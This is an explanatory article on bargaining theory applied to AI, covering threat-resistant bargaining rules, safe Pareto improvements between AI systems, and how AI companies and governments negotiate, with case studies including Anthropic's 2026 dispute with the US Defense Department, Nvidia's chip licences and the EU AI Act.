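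Each side may also honestly think its own demand is fair. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that AI systems might learn or adopt commitments to reject unfair offers because these make them harder to exploit. Two systems with different standards of fairness could then end up in a conflict neither wanted. The article compares this with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually 42% to 48% among Western students but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Greater intelligence would not necessarily remove the problem, because several standards can be reasonable.

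### Threat-resistant solutions

Another approach builds the refusal to reward threats into the bargaining rule. The ROSE value, which the pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposed in 2022, replaces the threat point with one that threats cannot change. Each party's starting point is its payoff in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. If the leader and follower can divide 100 units in any way, that outcome gives everything to the other party, so both start at zero. A symmetric rule then divides the gains 50–50, whatever either side threatens to do.

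In this simple case the solution effectively gives no-deal payoffs zero weight, so a party with a good enough alternative will still walk away. It also helps only if both sides use it, and *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that Diffractor doesn't address how they would come to agree on it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements leave the threats in place but limit the damage when talks fail. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. Each party commits to change how it handles a dispute, if the other does too, in a way that is certain to leave neither worse off. For example, two states that would otherwise fight over territory might hold a lottery for it, with each state's odds equal to its chance of winning the war.

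But they might not agree on which improvement to use. One state might accept only those odds, while the other insisted on an even chance. DiGiovanni and co-authors (2024) therefore looked for improvements that each party would have reason to adopt by itself. Their summary uses two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that can divide territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. If each commits to demanding everything, they go to war and both end up with −50. The worst efficient outcome for either country is to get none of the territory, which leaves it with zero. DiGiovanni and co-authors show that, under certain assumptions, both countries can guarantee themselves at least zero, so they avoid the war.

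To do so, each country writes a bargaining programme that the other can read. The programme works out what would happen by default and, if the result is bad, lists the outcomes the country would accept instead. The two programmes then choose an efficient outcome that appears on both lists. Each list can also depend on the other country's list. A country can safely add outcomes that bring its rival up to the guaranteed minimum, because the rival gains nothing by exploiting them. If the country offered more, the rival could insist on that larger amount, so the guarantee stops at zero and does not reach an equal split.

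The assumptions are demanding. Both sides must know all the possible strategies and what each outcome is worth to the other. They must make their commitments independently, and each must be certain that the other's commitment is real, perhaps because it can read the other's source code. Each must also believe that the other won't bargain more aggressively because of the change.

That last belief matters because replacing war with something milder makes aggressive demands less dangerous. Suppose Aliceland can have 50 for certain or demand all 100. If failure leads to war, which is worth −50 to Aliceland, the demand is worth making only when its chance of success is above two thirds. If failure brings zero instead, a chance above one half is enough. The method works only if each country can check that the other would have made the same demands if failure meant war. Advanced AI systems might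 be able to prove this to each other, but governments cannot at present.

Even when it works, a safe Pareto improvement does not remove the reward for threats. The parties bargain as they would have anyway, so the better-armed side still gets better terms. A safe Pareto improvement could also increase arming if the parties treated the replacement as their new disagreement point. In the spending model, replacing a conflict that destroys a fifth of the total with a lottery that destroys nothing would raise each side's spending from 20 to 25.

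In the running example, the guarantee adds nothing because the leader gets 20 and the follower 10 without a deal, which is better than conceding everything. The guarantee would help when failed talks could lead to something worse than surrender, such as a nuclear war or a disaster caused by AI.

### Choosing the rule before the positions are clear

Choosing among these rules is itself a bargaining problem, since a leader with strong threats will prefer Nash's rule and a follower will prefer an equal split. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AI systems could not solve this by negotiating over which rule to use, because they would then need a rule for that negotiation. It thinks today's developers are better placed to agree than the more capable systems that will follow, because the developers know less about which arrangement would favour them but can already see that a conflict would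 be bad for everyone.

States have sometimes restricted technologies in advance. Canfil's *Controlling Tomorrow* (2017) collects such agreements going back to 1850 and studies two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. AI is a harder case because the United States and China already have some idea which of them is ahead. They are less sure who will be ahead in ten years, so they might agree more easily on a rule for dividing distant gains than on one for next year's.

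## How AI companies and governments bargain with each other

A treaty between two states on AI would mostly govern systems that private companies build, so each government also has to reach agreements with those companies. Governments and companies already bargain over contracts, export licences, safety rules and what a customer may do with a model. The same bargaining theory applies as between two states, but a government and a company are less alike than two states are. The government writes many of the laws that determine what the company would get without a deal, though the company can ask the courts to overrule the government.

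### What each side can do if talks fail

The table sorts the moves of AI companies and governments into impasse payoffs, outside options and threats. Many of the threats also hurt the side that carries them out.

| Move | Kind of fallback | Cost to the side that makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Government buys from a rival | Outside option | Switching costs, perhaps a weaker product |
| Government uses compulsory powers | Outside option, since it needs no consent | Lawsuits, less cooperation from staff |
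| Government ends a contract | Threat, unless it has another supplier | Loss of the service |
| Government fines the company or shuts it out of other business | Threat | Little, unless the government needs the company |
| Government refuses a licence | Threat, if it would grant the licence in a deal | Lost tax and export income |
| Government passes a new law | Threat, if it would drop the law in a deal | Possibly slower growth |
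| Company sells to other customers | Impasse payoff | Little |
| Company sues | Raises its impasse payoff if a court suspends a penalty | Legal fees, a worse relationship |
| Company withholds a product | Threat | Lost sales |
| Company relocates | Outside option | Loss of staff, data centres and home customers |
| Company mobilises political support | Threat | Possible retaliation |

As with chip limits between states, a safety law that the government would pass in any case is not a threat.

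Governments can compel companies in ways that states at peace can't really compel each other. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total, and compelling the company to supply its product would be worth 55 to the government after accounting for lawsuits and ill will. The company could then expect no more than 45 from the agreement.

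### A contract worth 100

Suppose a government and an AI company can sign a contract worth 100 in total, and neither gets anything while they negotiate. They split the 100 equally. If a rival supplier would leave the government with 45 after payment, the split stays the same under the outside option principle, because the government already expects 50. If the rival would leave the government with 60, the company has to match that and keeps 40.

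A penalty works differently. Suppose the government will shut the company out of other business worth 20 until they agree. The company's no-deal payoff falls from 0 to −20, so the half-the-difference formula gives it 40 instead of 50, even if the government never imposes the penalty.

| Situation | Government gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| No rival and no penalty | 50 | 50 |
| Rival worth 45 to the government | 50 | 50 |
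| Rival worth 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Rival worth 60, but switching costs 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Penalty of 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Penalty of 20 that costs the government 8 to impose | 56 | 44 |
| Penalty of 20 with an even chance that a court annuls it | 55 | 45 |
| Rival worth 60 and penalty of 20 | 60 | 40 |

In the last row, the government gets no more from having both the rival and the penalty than it would from either alone. With the penalty, it already gets 60 in the talks, so it gains nothing by threatening to leave. A government with a good second supplier therefore has little reason to punish the first one to get better terms, unless the penalty is larger than 20.

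### Competing laboratories and dependent governments

A rival laboratory matters most when it bids for the same contract at the same time. Suppose the best system creates 100 units of value for the government, the second-best creates 80, and a government bargaining with one company gets half the value. The government can then expect 50 from the first company, but only 40 if it leaves to bargain with the second alone. If both companies bid at once, however, the second will accept any price that covers its costs, so it can offer the government nearly all of the 80. The first company has to match that offer and keeps only about 20, the difference in value between the two systems.

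Bidding also makes racing more rewarding. A company that improves its system from 100 to 110 keeps half of the improvement if it has no rivals, but all of it in the bidding contest, at least until the second company catches up.

Competition also pushes companies to drop safety conditions. If every company refused to allow a particular use of its models, the government could not buy that use anywhere, but each company would gain by allowing it while the others refused. Suppose two equal companies insist on the same condition, and the government picks one at random and splits the 100 evenly with it. Each company expects 25. If only one drops the condition, it is certain to win the contract and get 50, so each will drop the condition unless doing so costs it more than 25. The companies could agree to keep the condition, though competition law might forbid such an agreement.

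Depending on a single laboratory weakens the government instead. An agency that has built its software around one model has to repeat security tests, retrain staff and rewrite programs before it can use another. In the table, a switching cost of 15 lowers the value of a rival from 60 to 45 and restores the equal split. The government would therefore pay up to 10 in advance to keep a second supplier ready.

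### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, in talks about a new deployment, the department told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

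At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" and gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the court's order, later pointed out that Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security if he declared it a supply chain risk, but as essential if he forced it to supply Claude.

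Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March. It was the first American company to receive that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

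Without a deal, Anthropic stood to lose far more than the contract. It told the court that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Over a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with concerns about the consequences.

Without a deal, the department had to replace a product it used heavily. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, which relays a BBC investigation, describes Claude as deeply integrated into Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence. People familiar with the matter said that the military had used Claude in operations against Iran. The department missed its own end-of-August deadline for removing Claude. One person told the BBC that staff had used Anthropic's models throughout the dispute, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu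 z AI*. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a fast-tracked migration. The department has since confirmed that it no longer uses the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Both sides could withstand the breakdown, though it hurt both. The department signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the breakdown. Anthropic could hold out because a court suspended most of the penalty within a month.

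Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the appeals court that it had to sue twice because the government had invoked two statutes. In California, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for public criticism. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused in April to suspend the designation under the second statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

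The same judges upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought the legal definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

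On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

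For now, the government can threaten less than it announced. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on anything else. Justice Department lawyers had conceded during the California case that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. If the original measures would reduce Anthropic's payoff by 20 units and exclusion from defence work would reduce it by 5, the rulings would raise the company's payoff in any later deal by 7.5 units.

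### Why the threats did not produce a deal

Nash's theory explains the choice of threats here better than the result. Suppose the contract was worth 100 and the penalty was 1,000. The formula then gives Anthropic 50 − 500 = −450, so it should have accepted terms that would lose it far more than the contract would bring in. Its refusal makes more sense if it expected the courts to annul the penalty. If it put the chance of that at 90%, its expected loss from the penalty falls to 100 and the formula gives it zero. It may also have seen conceding as a very large loss in itself, since it told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

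In theory, the parties also sign whichever deal creates the most value, and their threats affect only the price. If the two restrictions mattered more to Anthropic than to the department, Anthropic should have kept them and charged less, and if they mattered more to the department, Anthropic should have dropped them and charged more. Neither happened, and the department gave up a product that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". Payment could not easily settle the dispute because a concession would also have affected each side's other relationships. The department did not want any supplier to hold a veto, and Anthropic had built its public reputation on restrictions like these.

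The government's lawyers offered another explanation. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) quotes one of them on a "very real prospect of new red lines". A department that relies more on Claude each year has reason to fear that Anthropic will ask for more once Claude is harder to replace. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with the customer as the party that expects to grow weaker. It justifies finding other suppliers, but does much less to justify attacking the company's unrelated business. In the contract example, such an attack gains nothing extra for a government with a good alternative.

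Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. That could still be a bargaining strategy, because other suppliers might give in sooner after seeing what happened to Anthropic when it refused. Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

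The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that on 4 March, the day after the date on the designation, the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". This fits Abreu and Pearce's model, in which parties carry out threats while they continue to talk, better than it fits a real fear of sabotage. The court also noted that the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Judge Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. A threat that a party will carry out anyway gives the other side no reason to concede, but Anthropic had no way of knowing in February that conceding might not help.

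### Chip licences in return for a share of sales

American chip controls also let the US government sell export licences to its own companies. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for licences. Trump said that he had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. The share was later 25% for Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip.

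Without a licence, Nvidia would lose its Chinese sales of these chips but could keep selling elsewhere. In the quarter to July 2025 it sold no H20 chips to customers in China, and its total revenue still rose 56% from a year earlier. The government would lose only its share of the sales, and officials who wanted to keep the chips out of China would have considered the absence of a deal a success. Either side could wait, though Nvidia warned that Chinese competitors would use the time to take over the market.

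The formula can reproduce both percentages. Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs 40 to make, so that a licence creates a profit of 60. If neither side gets anything without a deal, the government should get 30. It gets 15 if Nvidia's no-deal payoff is 30 units higher than the government's, perhaps because Nvidia could use the same factory capacity to earn half the profit elsewhere. It gets 25 if the difference is 10. But these no-deal payoffs are chosen to match the result, and other choices would match any share of the profit, so the theory doesn't explain the terms.

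It also leaves out two obstacles. The first is legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. In August 2025 Nvidia reported that the government had not published a rule to put the 15% arrangement into effect. In January 2026 the administration turned to a 25% import tariff on some advanced chips, which it can collect when H200s pass through the United States on their way to China. The second obstacle is a lack of sales. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, so the two sides have had little revenue to share.

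Nvidia gave up a quarter of its revenue from the sales in exchange for Washington giving up a restriction it had defended on national security grounds. If the chips were dangerous in Chinese hands, that danger should have reduced the total value of the deal, and the payment would not remove it. Critics could fairly conclude that the government had either exaggerated the risk earlier or sold the licence for too little.

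### Market access in the European Union

The EU's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

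A company that doesn't reach an understanding with the Commission has to pay a fine, fight in court or leave Europe. Suppose its worldwide turnover is €50 billion and it earns a profit of €1 billion a year in Europe. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion. Paying that once costs less than giving up the European profit for good, so the company stays. If it expected the same fine every year, it would leave. Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, it is largest relative to European profit for companies that do little of their business in Europe, and those companies can also leave most easily.

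An AI company that left the European market would hurt European users as well as itself, but users would not lose much if other providers stayed. The European Commission is therefore in a stronger bargaining position against one company than it would be against all of them together.

The EU AI Act lets AI providers and the European Commission bargain before the Commission imposes anything. The Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. It must also consider such commitments when it sets a fine.

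The enforcement powers are only a few months old, so any formal case would still be at an early stage. Older disputes are a better guide to how companies behave. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he backed down within days.

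Meta has been more willing to hold out against the EU. In 2024 it kept some models that handle images as well as text away from EU users. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for complying with the AI Act, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta was then giving its models away, so withholding one cost it little direct revenue. American companies can also hope for support from the US government, since Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against them.

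As the theory predicts, companies with paying customers in Europe conceded quickly, and the company with the least to lose by staying away resisted. But a company might also sign the code because it already followed most of it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Anthropic signed four days after it lost its case in Washington.

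Without the accord, the companies would have stayed under the same rules as before, including state laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress would have to pass any comprehensive federal law, and Trump is wary of strict rules. Both sides could have waited more or less indefinitely.

The companies may have wanted to make a stricter law less likely. If they saw a 10% chance of a law that would cost them 40 units, and thought the accord would prevent it, they should have been willing to accept voluntary controls costing up to 4. The government got a visible response to public concern without passing a law. The accord's mild terms are consistent with a bargain in which neither side expected to lose much if talks failed, but they are equally consistent with companies promising what they already did or wanted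 to do anyway. Better evidence of a bargain would be a company keeping its promise at a loss, for example by delaying a profitable model because an auditor objected.

### Whether capability protects a company or invites control

The best argument that capability strengthens a company's bargaining position is based on the government's alternatives. If the company's system is worth 100 and a rival's would leave the government with 60, the company gets 40. If the company improves its system to 160 while the rival's stays the same, an equal split gives each side 80. That is more than the government could get from the rival, so the rival no longer affects the deal, and the company's payoff has doubled.

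Anthropic's experience in 2026 offers some evidence that a government may keep talking to a company it has publicly condemned if it needs the company's product. In April, a few weeks after the designation, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports in the court record said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. By the time the department stopped using Claude, Amodei had met Trump twice in one week, according to TVN24.

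The counterargument is that a government has more to gain from taking over a more capable system. Suppose a takeover would preserve 90% of a system's value but cause the government a fixed loss of 50 units through lawsuits, reduced trust and political opposition.

| Value of the system | Value of a takeover to the government | Company gets in a deal | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 50 | 50% |
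| 200 | 130 | 70 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 15% |

The company's payoff still grows, but the government no longer needs to share equally and gets most of the extra value. A government may also object to a private company having so much power, however good the terms. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and the appeals court was reluctant to second-guess him in wartime. Nuclear technology is a precedent, since Congress gave the federal government a monopoly over the material for nuclear weapons in 1946 and didn't let private companies into nuclear power until 1954.

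The table depends on how much of the system's value would survive a government takeover. If half or less survived, a takeover would never be worth more to the government than an equal split, however capable the system became. A laboratory's value lies partly in researchers who could resign and in the next model, which they have not yet built. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that foreign mining companies lose their bargaining power once they have paid for a mine, because the host government can then run it without them. Data centres are as hard to move as mines, but a seized model would soon be out of date if the people who made it left.

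The law can also make a takeover harder and more expensive. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so the cost of a takeover should grow with the value of the company. Neither obstacle rules out a takeover, because Congress could authorise what Truman attempted without its approval.

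States can also gain some control of a company without seizing it. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel was struggling and had fallen behind its competitors, which suggests that a company's weakness can also lead a state to intervene.

On balance, the evidence suggests that capability helps a company as long as the government can still manage without it. In 2026 Hegseth raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic, but the government excluded it instead, probably because three other laboratories could do much of the same work. If one laboratory were far ahead of the rest, excluding it would hurt the government much more, and compulsion would look more attractive. Researchers' willingness to stay would then matter a lot. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic while their own companies were taking on work for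 Hegseth's department, which suggests that a government could not count on researchers' cooperation.
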